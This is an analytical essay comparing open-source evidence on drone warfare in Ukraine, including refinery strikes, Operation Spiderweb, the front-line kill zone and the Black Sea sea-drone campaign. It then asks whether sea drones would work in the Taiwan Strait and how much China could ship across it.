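| November 2026 | 6,421 | 15,848 |

Reports of missile and drone damage have become much more frequent near Ukraine's front line than far from it, even though a Shahed can reach any town in the country. CSIS counted the days per month with at least one report of such damage in each region. Between 2023 and 2025, that number rose from 2 to 12 in the typical front-line region, from 3 to 7 in coastal and southern regions, and from 2 to 3 in regions far from the front.

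Counted in days with damage, the strike gradient over Ukraine became steeper between 2023 and 2025, even though Russia was launching far more drones. This measure ignores how bad the damage was, and part of the gap between regions reflects Russia's choice of targets, such as the power grid east of the Dnipro river and the port region of Odesa. But CSIS adds that drones heading west often need longer, more complex routes and run a greater risk of interception, as one would expect if air defences stop a share of the drones along every stretch.

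Russia's strikes do serious harm. On 13 December 2025, a Russian attack with missiles and nearly 500 drones left more than a million Ukrainians without power. CSIS found that damage reports rise by nearly 20 per cent in winter. Even so, Russia has not broken Ukraine's political cohesion or fully disabled its grid.

### Ukraine's campaign against refineries

Ukraine's drones have flown further than Russia's. ABC News' *Russia fends off swarms of Ukrainian drones a day* (2026), an Associated Press report, describes a hit on an oil refinery in Omsk, in Siberia, about 2,500 km from the border. At the drones' cruising speed of 150 km/h, the flight would take almost 17 hours. They carry only about 50 kg of explosive, but a refinery is large, flammable and stationary, so a small warhead in the right place does a great deal of damage. By contrast, a drone that hit the Kerch Bridge between Crimea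 and Russia on 16 November 2026 interrupted car traffic only temporarily.

Thomas Withington, an air-defence specialist at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a London think tank, told the Associated Press that as a rule of thumb one drone in ten gets through. If that rule and the Russian ministry's count were both right, about 1,760 Ukrainian drones would have got through in November, or nearly 60 a day. Neither number is very reliable, but there is other evidence of the damage.

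The best measure of the effect of Ukraine's drone attacks is how much oil Russia still processes. Meduza's *Ukrainian drone attacks have cut the amount of oil Russia refines* (2026) cites estimates, given to Reuters by two industry sources, that Russian refineries processed more than 700,000 tonnes a day in late October and about 400,000 by mid-November, against a peacetime capacity of 930,000. The attacks had disrupted or halted work at 15 of the 35 largest plants, up from nine a week earlier. The timing supports a link between the attacks and the drop, because Ukraine had resumed regular attacks on refineries only in late October, after an energy ceasefire collapsed, according to Meduza.

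Ukrainian figures are higher, partly because they measure different things. UNITED24 Media's *Russia Tries to Keep Fuel Flowing* cites a Ukrainian military intelligence figure of a 55.4 per cent fall since January. Militarnyi's *Deep Strikes in November* (2026) counts about 60 per cent of refining capacity as "affected", which is a looser measure than the amount of oil plants have stopped processing.

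The economic effect took time to appear. On 10 November, Russia was still exporting diesel even though about 30 per cent of its refining capacity was disrupted, according to Murdoch (2026), in *Reuters: Ukrainian drone strikes disrupt 30% of Russia's oil refining capacity*. By 1 December it was buying fuel abroad, and its refining had fallen to the lowest level since the late 1990s, according to Bloomberg reporting cited in RBC-Ukraine's *Ukraine's strikes on refineries revert Russian oil refining to past levels*. These reports do not show that Russian units at the front ran short of fuel, since the army can be given priority for what remains.

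### Operation Spiderweb

Ukraine's most famous strike on Russian air bases used short-range drones. On 1 June 2025 the country's security service, the SBU, attacked four air bases deep inside Russia, including one in Siberia more than 4,000 km from Ukraine. Air Data News reports that the SBU launched 117 drones from concealed containers near the bases. These were FPV drones, which could not have crossed the front and flown a hundredth of that distance on their own. Agents smuggled them into Russia, and cargo trucks whose drivers did not know what they were carrying took them the rest of the way. Meier reports in *Ukrainian drone attack on Russia reportedly destroyed a dozen planes, US says* that the planning took 18 months.

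The SBU claimed to have hit 41 aircraft, and President Zelensky said half of them were beyond repair. The Kyiv Independent's *Reuters: Ukraine struck fewer Russian bombers during Operation Spiderweb than estimated* reported that American officials had given Reuters much lower figures. The Insider, a Russian investigative outlet, compared satellite images with video from the drones in *Operation Spiderweb*. Janes (2025), a defence intelligence publisher, used radar images of a single base, Olenegorsk in the far north.

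| Source of the count | Aircraft hit | Aircraft destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| SBU and Zelensky | 41 | about half of the 41 |
| US officials, via The Kyiv Independent | up to 20 | about 10 |
| The Insider | up to 23, from video | 15, from satellite images |
| Janes, Olenegorsk only | no figure | 5 (four Tu-95MS bombers and a transport aircraft) |

Some of the disagreement is over the difference between aircraft hit and aircraft lost, since a bomber with a hole in its wing counts as hit but may fly again. But independent evidence does not support the figure of 41. The SBU also said it had hit 34 per cent of Russia's cruise-missile carriers. Together, its two figures imply a fleet of about 120, so a loss of 10 to 15 aircraft would be 8 to 12 per cent of it.

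Even by the lowest count, ten aircraft destroyed, the attack used only about twelve drones per aircraft, and at ordinary FPV prices all 117 drones would have cost less than $100,000. Most of the effort went into planning the attack and keeping it secret.

In Boulding's terms, each truck was a forward base that the enemy did not know about. The drones had to fly only the last few kilometres, because road freight had carried them the rest of the way for the price of a delivery. This method works best once, because after the attack Russia could search trucks and shelter or move its bombers. It also needs a land route with ordinary traffic to hide in, or an equivalent. Ukraine's refinery campaign, which uses drones that fly the whole way, has continued night after night, though at a far higher cost per drone that arrives.

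### How wide the kill zone has grown

The kill zone is the belt around the front in which drones and other weapons are likely to find and hit anything that moves. The first FPV drones covered only a few kilometres. By late 2025 Michael Kofman, a military analyst at the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, estimated that the belt reached 20 to 25 km from the forward troops (quoted in *Sheet VII · 25 km band*). *Ukraine's Intermediate-Range Strike Campaign and New Mechanized Attacks* (2026), from the Institute for the Study of War (ISW), another Washington think tank, gave 15 to 25 km in May 2026. *Drones buzz overhead, troops hunker underground in Ukraine's hellish kill zone* (Myre, 2026) gave 10 to 20 miles (16 to 32 km) on both sides of the line for October.

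By these figures, the belt widened only a little in a year, but the distance at which drones attack individual vehicles grew quickly. In mid-2025, according to RBC-Ukraine, a Ukrainian drone costing around €7,000 could hit targets 60 km away or more. In March 2026, DroneXL (2026), citing The Telegraph, reported that drones' reach had grown from 31 miles (50 km) to 93 miles (150 km) and called this a tripling of the kill zone.

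| Date | Belt where drones are thick | Reach against targets behind the front |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2025 | no figure | 60 km or more |
| November 2025 | 20–25 km | no figure |
| March 2026 | no figure | 150 km |
| May 2026 | 15–25 km | more than 160 km |
| October 2026 | 16–32 km | no figure |

A truck 10 km from the front is likely to meet a drone on any daytime trip. A truck 150 km away will probably reach its destination, but its driver can no longer count on that, and the army has to use guns, radars and interceptors to guard the road.

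### What share of the losses drones cause

Thomas (2026) reported in *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes* that Mykhailo Fedorov, until recently Ukraine's defence minister, credits drones with more than 95 per cent of battlefield strikes. Their share of the soldiers and vehicles lost may differ, because one shell may wound several people and several drones may chase one truck.

Ukraine's defence ministry counted 302,000 Russians killed or wounded by drones between January and late October 2026, according to *Russian Losses From Ukrainian Drone Strikes Exceed 300,000 personnel this year* (2026), from the Ukrainian military's news agency, ArmyInform. The ministry includes only cases that a unit has recorded on video in its battle-management system and that a government office has then verified. The monthly count peaked at 33,989 in March and was 27,829 for the first 25 days of October,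 according to h.ua's *Українські дрони задепонували або поранили 302 тисячі російських військових* (2026).

At the same daily rate, drone casualties for the full month of October would come to about 34,500. *Map shows Russia losing ground amid heaviest casualties since start of war* (Cole, 2026) gives Ukraine's estimate of all Russian casualties that month as more than 54,000. Drones would then account for about 64 per cent of the total, well short of 95 per cent. The true share could be higher, because some drone casualties never appear on video and the overall estimate may be too high. Both figures come from the Ukrainian side. Still, "roughly two-thirds" is a safer description than "nearly all", and it leaves a large share to mines, artillery, bombs and rifles.

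Ukrainian commanders also claim that up to 70 per cent of Russian casualties now die, according to UNITED24 Media's *Russia's Soldiers Are Increasingly Dying Instead of Being Wounded*. In most modern wars, the wounded have outnumbered the dead several times. If the claim is even partly right, one likely reason is that the wounded must now cross the same 20 km as everyone else, on stretchers or in vehicles that drones can see.

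### Moving and feeding an army under drones

An attacking army normally gathers men and armour near the front, breaks through at one point and advances through the gap. According to ISW, neither side has been able to gather enough forces within 30 km of the front to do this. Since 2025 Russia has mostly attacked by infiltration instead. One to three soldiers slip between Ukrainian positions, hide in cellars, woods or pipes, and wait at an agreed point until enough others arrive for a frontal assault on a strongpoint. This leaves Russian and Ukrainian positions mixed together, with no continuous line.

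Machines now supply such positions. CSIS describes small, isolated teams that live entirely on drone deliveries. It finds that the drone pilots' post has replaced the fortified trench as the strong position, because its crew watches the surrounding ground and manages resupply and evacuation. In October 2026 ArmyInform announced that Ukraine was the first country to develop drones specifically for evacuating casualties. Fedorov has called for an "Army of Robots".

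The loads in this example are invented but plausible. Suppose four soldiers at a forward post need 40 kg of water, food, batteries and ammunition a day. A heavy drone that lifts 10 kg could supply them in four flights, and a ground robot (a small uncrewed vehicle on tracks or wheels) could bring five days' worth in one 200 kg load. A mechanised company on the attack might need 5 tonnes of fuel and shells a day, which would take 500 drone flights or 25 robot trips, and twice as many if half of them failed to arrive. Heavy drones and ground robots can therefore sustain a thin garrison under threat from enemy drones, but they are a poor substitute for the trucks that supply a large attack.

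Those trucks are now in danger far behind the front. In May 2026 Ukrainian drones attacked tankers and military vehicles on the main road through Mariupol, more than 100 km from the front, and Russian officials and bloggers reported attacks more than 160 km away. ISW links many of these attacks to the Hornet, a cheap American-made drone with a range of 150 km. Russian bloggers said its AI guidance and its connection through Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, let it work despite jamming. RSIS (2026), a Singaporean school of international studies, describes such drones as homing in on convoys semi-autonomously. Autonomy here means staying on a chosen target, which helps the drone hit a moving truck.

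ISW's review of located video found at least 35 trucks and other vehicles hit near highways in May, and at least 10 freight trains and fuel wagons hit or damaged in March and April. Those are small numbers for an army of hundreds of thousands, although video misses some attacks. The threat of attack had a wider effect than the hits. On 21 May the Russian-installed governor of occupied Kherson restricted civilian trucks on the road to Crimea. Russia also brought back Soviet-era armoured trains to carry supplies and protect repair crews. RUSI's *Ukraine's Logistics Targeting Raises Questions for Russia's Rear Defences* reports that drones have destroyed or immobilised locomotives on these trains too.

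Justin Bronk, an airpower specialist at RUSI, argued in the institute's *How Ukraine's new drone tactics are causing chaos for the Russian army* (2026) that Ukrainian strikes deep inside Russia forced Russia to move air defences away from the front, which left the roads behind the front open to medium-range drones. A cheap drone sent to attack a refinery can therefore raise the cost of supplying troops a thousand kilometres away.

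This kind of reach can also be lost suddenly. On 1 February 2026 SpaceX cut off Russian users of Starlink in Ukraine. In ISW's assessment, the cutoff quickly weakened Russia's ability to attack Ukrainian supply lines at longer ranges, though not close to the front, and Russia began looking for substitutes such as networks of relay drones.

### Why Russia still gained ground

Although drones make movement so dangerous, Russia still advanced in 2025. It took 13.2 square kilometres a day by ISW's count, or about 4,800 over the year, which is less than 1 per cent of Ukraine. It could do so partly because the front is thinly held. Drones stop Ukraine from packing its positions with infantry just as they stop Russia from massing for an assault, so two or three men can often find a gap between posts.

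Russia also used drones against Ukrainian supply lines. In early 2025, an elite unit called Rubikon began hunting vehicles well behind the front. By cutting the roads that supplied the defenders of Pokrovsk, Russia took the city after a 22-month campaign, but the capture did not lead to larger gains.

Older weapons have done much of what drones have not. Glide bombs, which are ordinary bombs fitted with wings and a guidance kit, let an aircraft attack from a distance with far more explosive than a small drone can carry. Ukraine's first domestically built glide bomb carries 250 kg, five times a Shahed's payload. Soldiers must still occupy ground to hold it, and artillery and mines still cover the ground between their posts. The spokesman of a Ukrainian assault brigade described the kill zone to NPR as full of both, along with drones. Jamming and air defence limit how close a drone can operate,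 and DroneXL attributes Ukraine's longer reach in 2026 to its systematic destruction of Russian air-defence and jamming systems.

Russia gained less ground in 2026 and suffered more casualties for each square kilometre it took. In the first four months it advanced 2.9 square kilometres a day, compared with 9.76 in the same months of 2025, and in April it had a net loss of 116 square kilometres. In October, Cole reports, ISW found that Russia had lost more ground than it had secured, for the second month running. *Putin's Army Gained Just EIGHT Square Miles in November* (Smart and Pfarrer, 2026) gives ISW's figures for November, which show a net Russian gain of just under 20 square kilometres. The last column divides Ukraine's estimate of Russian casualties by the ground Russia took, without subtracting the ground it lost elsewhere.

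| 2026 | Ground Russia took (km²) | Net result for Russia | Russian casualties, Ukrainian estimate | Casualties per km² taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October | 137 | loss | more than 54,000 | about 390 |
| November | 197 | gain of just under 20 km² | 68,104 | about 350 |

Other sources disagree about November. Kostenko's Ukrainian article *ЗСУ вдалося відвоювати у листопаді 88 км² територій* (2026) has Ukraine regaining 88 square kilometres and counts November as the fourth month of the year with a net Russian loss. Jomini of the West's weekly tracker, *The Ground War Slowed. It Did Not Turn* (2026), records six net losses in a row up to 30 November. Trackers can reasonably draw the map differently where positions are mixed together and a few hidden men may or may not control a village. In every version, Russia takes tens of thousands of casualties a month for almost no change in territory.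 Russia signed up roughly 29,000 contract soldiers a month in the first nine months of 2026, so on Ukraine's estimate its November casualties exceeded two months of recruitment, although some of the wounded will return.

### Cases that don't fit

The evidence so far suggests that drones have made it possible to strike further for less money, but have made it harder to move a force over the last few kilometres. The strongest evidence against this is Ukraine's use of armoured vehicles in 2026. In March, its vehicles reached points 19 km behind previously observed Russian positions in the south-east, and in May another attack got two to five kilometres behind them. ISW judged that sending armour that close to the Russian drone zone had been impossible in 2025.

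Ukraine managed it by first dismantling the Russian drone defence in one place. For months it struck radars, air-defence systems and drone crews, hitting 117 launch positions in one day in May. According to a Russian blogger, it then put 300 to 400 drones at once over a small sector 20 km deep. It also had better planning and more strike drones, about 1.3 for every Russian one. ISW advises suppressing the enemy's drones and guns in one area long enough to create a moving envelope in which troops can advance.

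This qualifies the finding but doesn't overturn it. The last kilometres are hard to cross while the enemy's drones are working. An army can get through by defeating the drones first, but the effort that takes should be counted as part of the advance. This preparation took Ukraine months and produced local gains. ISW wrote in May that neither side could yet manoeuvre on a larger scale, and in October Myre still described a front that had barely moved in four years.

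CSIS's regional figures show that distance still protected western Ukraine from much of the damage. Firepower travels further in the sense that long flights have become affordable, but that doesn't mean a drone aimed at Lviv is as likely to arrive as one aimed at Kharkiv.

### Evolution or revolution?

Those who doubt that drones have revolutionised war have several good arguments. Attacking an army's supplies behind the front is an old task that air forces call battlefield air interdiction, the term ISW uses for what Rubikon did. The stalemate also has a precedent in the First World War, when machine guns and artillery made the ground between the trenches deadly. Attackers learned to cross it behind a moving curtain of shellfire, which served much the same purpose as ISW's moving envelope. Drones also work together with mines, guns and prepared positions, so it is hard to say how much of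 the deadlock they would cause alone.

The record of countermeasures also supports the sceptics. Calcara and colleagues warned against assuming that defences would not adapt, and both sides have adapted repeatedly. Russia built the Rubikon unit, Ukraine began killing its operators in August 2025, and by early 2026 the unit had lost much of its effectiveness. ISW expects Russia to counter Ukraine's medium-range drones as well, though one Russian blogger thought in May that this was unlikely within six to twelve months.

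The evolutionary account explains less well who can now do these things. Interdicting a road 160 km behind the front is an old task, but it used to require an air force that could survive there, which a weaker state could not afford. Ukraine did it with cheap one-way drones, without control of the air, against a country with far more aircraft and air defences.

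## Would sea drones do in the Taiwan Strait what they did in the Black Sea?

Ukraine lost its navy in the first days of the 2022 invasion but still pushed Russia's Black Sea Fleet away from its coast. Sea drones, also called uncrewed surface vessels or USVs, played a large part in this, though many accounts understate the role of missiles. Taiwan also faces a far larger navy and has begun building its own sea drones.

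### From the *Moskva* to Benghazi

Early in the war the Russian fleet blockaded the port of Odesa and fired cruise missiles into Ukraine. Clark (2024) judges in *Sea Drones in the Russia-Ukraine War Inspire New Tactics* that the blockade did more harm than the missiles, because it stopped exports of grain and metals and caused food shortages from North Africa to the Middle East.

Missiles dealt Russia's Black Sea Fleet its first defeats. In April 2022 two Ukrainian Neptune anti-ship missiles sank its flagship, the cruiser *Moskva*. According to *The Black Sea Blueprint for Taiwan*, a study by Semenchenko, Carpenter and colleagues from Ukraine's Snake Island Institute, this sinking, later Harpoon missile strikes and the recapture of Snake Island made Russia drop its plans for a landing and pull its ships out of the north-western Black Sea. Ukraine then used sea drones to keep up the pressure.

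On the first combat mission of Ukraine's sea drones, in autumn 2022, five boats lost their Starlink connection. None reached the target and only two came back. On 29 October seven boats got into the harbour at Sevastopol, the Russian fleet's base in Crimea, and damaged a frigate and a minesweeper. Two attacks on reconnaissance ships failed in 2023, and Ukraine switched from small groups by day to larger groups at night. In February and March 2024, 25 boats sank a corvette, a landing ship and a patrol ship within five weeks.

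Russia moved the fleet to Novorossiysk, about 300 km east of Crimea. According to Clark, that was too far away to threaten Ukrainian shipping, and Ukraine restored its trade routes. Clark also thought the move had put the ships out of reach of Ukrainian drones and missiles, but they are now within reach. In December 2025 an underwater drone reportedly hit a Russian submarine. Zoria (2026), in *The drone boat type that sank Russian patrol ship Izumrud*, reports that a sea drone sank the *Izumrud* in July 2026 and that by November the same type of boat had beaten two Russian sea drones. Altman (2026), in *Ukrainian Sea Drones Strike Russian Black Sea Resort Town Of Sochi*, reports the first attack on Sochi's port, in September.

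Most of the recent damage at Novorossiysk came from the air. Ukraine's General Staff said a combined strike in August hit four warships (BlackSeaNews, *Сили оборони уразили чотири військові кораблі росіян у Новоросійську*). On 9 September Ukraine hit two frigates and a corvette with a new cruise missile, the Long Neptune. Satellite images showed that the missile damaged the frigates much more than drones had in August (Gossrow 2026, *Long Neptune Strike*).

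The farthest strike so far came on 22 November 2026, when sea drones sank the Russian corvette *Merkury* in the Libyan port of Benghazi. Cook (2026), in *How Ukraine destroyed Russian warship from 1,000 miles away*, says the ship cost about $200 million and entered service only in 2023. Altman and Rogoway (2026), in *Ukraine's Campaign Against Russian Naval Assets Far Beyond The Black Sea*, cite an Associated Press report that the boats set out from a Ukrainian-run base in western Libya, but could not confirm whether they started from land or from a ship. MarineLink's *Ukraine Sinks Russian Warship in Libyan Port* (2026) reports that eastern Libya's prime minister has asked the UN to investigate. If the boats left from near Tripoli, they had to travel about 650 km, within a Ukrainian sea drone's normal range of 800 km. A hidden forward base would then have spared them most of the journey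 from Ukraine, as the trucks did for the drones in Operation Spiderweb.

The table compares these attacks with two of the failures. In the last row, the number of boats comes from President Zelensky and the number stopped comes from the Associated Press. The other figures are from Semenchenko and colleagues.

| Target | Boats sent | Boats stopped | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| First mission, autumn 2022 | 5 | all | no hits |
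| *Ivan Khurs*, May 2023 | 3 | 2 | no serious damage |
| *Ivanovets*, February 2024 | 10 | several | sunk |
| *Caesar Kunikov*, February 2024 | 10 | 4, by Russia's count | sunk |
| Four ships in one attack, 2024 | at least 11 | 7 | at least 4 hits |
| *Merkury*, November 2026 | 7 | at least 4 | sunk |

Ukraine lost about half its boats even in successful attacks, but it could afford the losses. Semenchenko and colleagues put the price of one boat at up to $273,000, less than half a per cent of the $60 million to $70 million they give for the ship *Ivanovets*. The attack used ten boats, though, so the fairer figure is about 4 per cent.

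### How many ships, and what sank them

*The Battered Russian Black Sea Fleet* (Axe 2026) counts 20 of the fleet's 60 large ships as sunk or damaged by November 2026. *A Defense of Taiwan with Ukrainian Characteristics* (Bailey and Kagan 2024), an ISW study, put the share sunk at about a third two years earlier, and Clark put the share sunk or disabled at a third. Ukraine kept hitting ships in the meantime, so the three counts can't all be of the same thing. The evidence supports no figure more precise than about a third sunk or badly damaged.

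It is harder to say how much of this was due to drones. Clark credits sea drones and the equipment used with them for the whole third, even though it includes the *Moskva*, which missiles sank. The Diplomat's *The Drone Swarm Paradox in the Taiwan Strait* (2025) estimates that cruise missiles destroyed about half of the major Russian vessels lost, hitting them in port. Since missiles also sank the *Moskva* at sea, sea drones would account for less than half. The article doesn't list the ships, so readers can't check its estimate, and it predates the attacks on the *Izumrud* and the *Merkury*. It also argues that the 2022 attack on Sevastopol succeeded mainly because cruise missiles had already weakened Russian air defences and forced the fleet to bunch together.

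Turkey's closure of the Bosphorus to warships also mattered, because it has kept Russia from reinforcing its Black Sea fleet. Gossrow counts 17 Russian ships and submarines in or assigned to the Black and Caspian Seas that could fire Kalibr cruise missiles. Eight were still active in September, six were out of action because of damage, and three were intact but could not get back into the Black Sea.

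### What the campaign did to the gradient

Russia's ability to land troops and enforce a blockade near Ukraine's coast now falls very steeply with distance. Its warships could once sit off Odesa, a few hundred kilometres from their base, but now they rarely leave harbour. On 20 November 2026 the Ukrainian navy's spokesman said that Russian ships had put out into the Black Sea for the first time in half a year, according to BlackSeaNews' *Росія вперше за пів року вивела свої кораблі в Чорне море*.

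Russia's gradient for strikes hardly changed, because a ship that can't safely approach Odesa can still hit Kyiv with missiles. That same night, according to Axe, up to three ships fired 22 Kalibr missiles in a barrage of 117 that hit five power plants and four bridges.

Ukraine can now strike ships hundreds of kilometres away, and merchant ships can use its ports again. But the campaign weakened Russia's ability to project force at sea without giving Ukraine any of its own, because boats full of explosives can't land a battalion in Crimea or keep it supplied. That would be enough for Taiwan, which only wants to stop an army from crossing the strait.

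### The case for a Taiwanese fleet, and the case against

Semenchenko and colleagues want Taiwan to stockpile thousands of cheap sea drones. They expect the drones to slow a landing rather than destroy the Chinese navy. The drones would harass the landing's escorts, delay the ships that bring supplies to the beach, and attack large vessels as they unload in port. The study draws on interviews with Ukrainian operators, and its editor says the institute has no expertise in the Pacific.

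The Diplomat's June 2025 article argues, by contrast, that cheap, plentiful weapons suit war on land, while war at sea rewards ships that survive and sophisticated munitions. It relies on the naval analyst Joshua Tallis, who points to the longer distances at sea, the difficulty of rearming a ship and the need for bigger warheads. The first two objections apply much more to an American fleet crossing the Pacific than to Taiwan, whose boats would launch from its own beaches to fight less than 170 km away. The need for bigger warheads is a more serious problem for Taiwan.

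Both sides of the debate agree that sea drones work best alongside missiles. They disagree about how much the drones would add, which depends on conditions in the strait.

### Waves

Semenchenko and colleagues looked up the significant wave height, which is the average height of the highest third of the waves, where and when Ukrainian sea drones hit ten ships. It was below 1 m for six of the hits, and the highest figure was 1.61 m. The table compares these figures with conditions in the strait and the usual wave limits for landing equipment. Those limits come from American and Australian models because China doesn't publish its own.

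| | Significant wave height |
|---|---|
| Taiwan Strait, September average | about 1 m |
| Usual limit for hovercraft that carry troops ashore | 1.25 m |
| Roughest confirmed Ukrainian hit | 1.61 m |
| Roughest conditions for a hit, according to the SBU | 1.5–2 m |
| Usual limit for launching from large assault ships | 2.5 m |
| Taiwan Strait, January peak | 2.8 m |

In waves of about 1.25 to 2 m, sea drones can probably work when the hovercraft cannot. The paper also calls bad weather an opportunity, because waves and fog hide a small boat, while its wake is visible for dozens of kilometres in a calm sea. That is plausible, but nobody has tested it in the strait. The list also contains only successes, so it can't show the wave height at which boats start to fail. In midwinter both sides would often have to stop. If China had already captured a port, however, its ships could keep unloading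 behind a breakwater while the drones outside struggled. Taiwan's two sea drone designs, the Kuai Chi and the Endeavor Manta, give up range and speed for better handling in rough water, which suggests that its engineers take the problem seriously.

### Escorts, aircraft and jamming

Chinese warships would be harder to hit than Russian ones. A common Chinese frigate, the Type 054A, has a surface radar with a listed range of 28 km, against 22 km for Russia's newest Black Sea frigates. The Type 054A's latest close-range gun fires 11,000 rounds a minute, against 5,000 for the Russian ships' gun. A sea drone travelling at 42 knots needs about 20 minutes to cover 28 km and a little over two minutes to cross the last 3 km, where the Chinese gun is effective. These are catalogue figures, and China has never fought off an attack by sea drones. But it has had four years to watch Russia try, and Chinese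 firms already sell armed boats designed to hunt small craft.

To estimate how many boats Taiwan needs, Semenchenko and colleagues started from CSIS wargames in which Taiwan survived and China lost 113 to 138 ships. At ten boats per ship, as in the two attacks of February 2024, Taiwan would need 1,100 to 1,400 boats. That is 11 to 14 times the hundred or so Magura boats, Ukraine's best-known type, that they think Ukraine launched in a year. The estimate depends on the figure of ten boats per ship, which comes from attacks on single Russian ships. Attacking a convoy whose escorts cover one another would take more. But Taiwan could need fewer boats overall because mines and missiles would sink some of the ships, and the civilian ferries that China might use have few defences.

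The Kuai Chi also carries less explosive than a Magura, about 200 kg compared with up to 320 kg. Semenchenko and colleagues consider it suited to landing craft and missile boats. Against larger ships they expect a mission kill, meaning damage that stops a ship from doing its job without sinking it. China's Type 075 assault ships are far larger than any warship that a sea drone has sunk. Disabling one in the first hours of a landing might be enough, but this is a guess.

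The Black Sea offers better evidence about how sea drones fare against aircraft. From late 2023, helicopters with heat-sensing cameras were Russia's most effective defence against the drones, and Bailey and Kagan wrote in 2024 that Ukraine had no way to counter them. On 31 December that year, sea drones armed with air-to-air missiles shot down two helicopters, and in May 2025 they shot down two Su-30 fighters. Armed sea drones can therefore drive off the helicopters that would otherwise stop them, but Ukraine took about a year to develop this defence. China would have large air bases just across the strait, and in wargames, Taiwan loses most of its own aircraft early.

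Ukraine has partly solved the problem of jamming. After the failure in 2022, its engineers added a backup satellite antenna, and later inertial navigation and pre-programmed routes, which let boats finish some missions without a signal. According to Clark, the boats in a typical attack probably navigate themselves to a point near the target, and then operators steer them in by video. Clark believes that existing software could replace the operators, with boats waiting off a beach like a minefield and picking out ships that entered the zone. Ukraine's campaign doesn't provide evidence for this, because people chose the ships and usually steered the boats for the last stretch. The Diplomat adds that jam-proof links and autonomous guidance would make the boats too expensive to throw away. Taiwan's drone industry provides some support for that, since it avoids Chinese parts and pays up to ten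 times as much for some chips.

### Launching under fire, with little time

Ukraine could launch its drone boats from river deltas and estuaries that hid them. Most of Taiwan's western shore faces the strait directly and is lined with ports, factories and towns. Crews would have to truck boats five to seven metres long from storage to the water, in view of satellites and aircraft, and use the same few access points repeatedly. Penghu, an island group in the strait, has little room to hide boats because it covers only 127 square kilometres, and Taiwan's current boats lack the range to reach the strait from the mountainous east coast.

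The geography is not in doubt, but nobody knows how many boats would survive to be launched. Semenchenko and colleagues assume that China destroys between 25 and 75 per cent before launch, which raises the number Taiwan must buy to between 1,500 and 5,600. Taiwan plans for as many as 1,600. If it had all of them when a war began, it could lose about 30 per cent if it needed 1,100 boats, but only 12.5 per cent if it needed 1,400.

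Shallow water, tides and currents help Taiwan by forcing a landing fleet into a few predictable approaches over the last 20 to 30 km, so Taiwan knows roughly where to send its boats. But the crossing takes only hours, whereas Ukraine could wait weeks for a better night to attack, and its targets were often moored or on patrol. Ukraine also brought out a new version of its boats about every six months, learning from each failure. Taiwan would have to find, reach and hit moving convoys on days China had picked, using boat designs chosen before the war.

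Taiwan also couldn't easily replace the sea drones it lost. Ukraine brings in parts across its land borders with the European Union. In most invasion scenarios, China cuts off Taiwan by sea and air from the first day, for at least a month. China also makes more than 70 per cent of the world's lithium-ion batteries. About a year and a half passed between Ukraine's first raid on Sevastopol and the sinkings of early 2024. A Chinese landing could succeed or fail within weeks, so any sea drones that Taiwan hadn't built, hidden and supplied with spare parts by the first day would probably come too late.

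## What can China send across the strait, and at what cost?

A one-way drone can now cross the roughly 170 km of the Taiwan Strait cheaply, and it needs no harbour at the far end. An army has to cross the same distance and land with its vehicles on a defended shore, and ships then have to bring it fuel, food and ammunition every day. That depends on how many ships China has, where they can unload and how many of them sink.

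### How many troops fit in one trip

Kennedy, in *Crossing the Strait*, a book on how China might invade Taiwan, found that the Chinese navy's landing ships had room in about 2021 for 19,080 troops and about 666 armoured vehicles that can swim ashore. *Hellscape for Taiwan* (Pettyjohn and Campbell, 2026), a study for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, compares that troop capacity with the 156,115 Allied troops who landed in Normandy on the first day.

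The gap is somewhat smaller than it looks. About 23,400 of the Allied troops came by air, so roughly 133,000 came by sea. Kennedy's count also leaves out the army's own landing craft and the Type 075, an assault ship that can carry 1,200 troops. Naval News' *China continues to exploit commercial shipping for sealift* cites a US naval intelligence count of three Type 075s. Estimates of the army's craft range from 80 to 200, and each can carry 200 troops if it carries no tanks. Adding three assault ships and 80 craft would raise the number of troops carried in one trip to about 38,700, but the craft are old and slow and need fairly mild weather.

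The Normandy figure is per day and Kennedy's is per trip, so comparing them requires an estimate of turnaround time. A ship at 20 knots crosses the strait in under five hours. In another chapter of *Crossing the Strait*, Chieh Chung found that the PLA, China's armed forces, apparently wants a brigade to load within four hours. If unloading also took four hours, a round trip would take about 17 hours. One trip a day is therefore a fair assumption, and two would require much faster loading and unloading.

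Baird Maritime's *China's "shadow navy" rehearses for Taiwan invasion*, a Reuters investigation, cites Taiwanese and American experts who put the navy's first wave at about 20,000 troops and the force needed to subdue Taiwan at 300,000 to a million or more. Axe (2021), in *The Chinese Navy Could Mobilize The World's Biggest Transport Fleet*, gives a figure as high as two million. At 20,000 troops a trip, the landing ships would need 15 trips to carry even 300,000, assuming no losses.

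### Ferries, beaches and a portable pier

China plans to close the gap with civilian ships, which its laws let the military take over. The naval analyst Thomas Shugart estimates that military and civilian ships together could carry about 60,000 troops and the equipment of eight heavy brigades in a first wave, according to Asia Times. The most useful civilian ships are roll-on/roll-off ferries and car carriers, because tanks and trucks can drive on and off. Kennedy cites PLA experts who counted 63 suitable ones. The Strategist, an Australian policy site, puts the number below 50 but says it could double or triple by 2032, and Army Recognition reported that shipyards were building more than 70 ferries for completion by 2026. The counts probably use different definitions. Crews are a weaker point, since a 2017 PLA study found that many shipping companies neglected their crews' military training.

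A ferry also needs somewhere to unload. Most Chinese ferries use terminals built to fit their ramps. At an ordinary quay the crew has to moor the ship stern-first, in wind and current, and wait for a tide that doesn't make the ramp too steep. Taiwan would probably try to block or blow up its own ports before China captured them. Axe counted 10 major ports and 14 possible landing beaches, and only a handful of the beaches suit large landings, according to the Taipei Times (2025).

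The PLA has spent the past few years developing ways to land forces without a port. *Flooding the Zone* (Shugart and Dahm, 2026) reports that in the summer of 2025 open-decked civilian landing craft put vehicles directly onto a beach, whereas in earlier exercises such ships had only sailed from port to port. Kennedy's *RO-RO Ferries and the Expansion of the PLA's Landing Ship Fleet* describes ferries that launch amphibious armoured vehicles offshore. For heavier traffic, China has built the Shuiqiao, a set of three barges on legs that link into a pier 820 m long. *Bridges Over Troubled Waters* (Dahm and Shugart, 2025) reported that the first set had formed a pier on a Chinese beach in March 2025 and that a second was under construction. The piers can receive five roll-on/roll-off ships at a time (The Maritime Executive, *China's "Invasion Barge" Piers Can Receive Five Ro/Ros at a Time*).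 The US Naval War College thinks "hundreds of vehicles" could cross in an hour.

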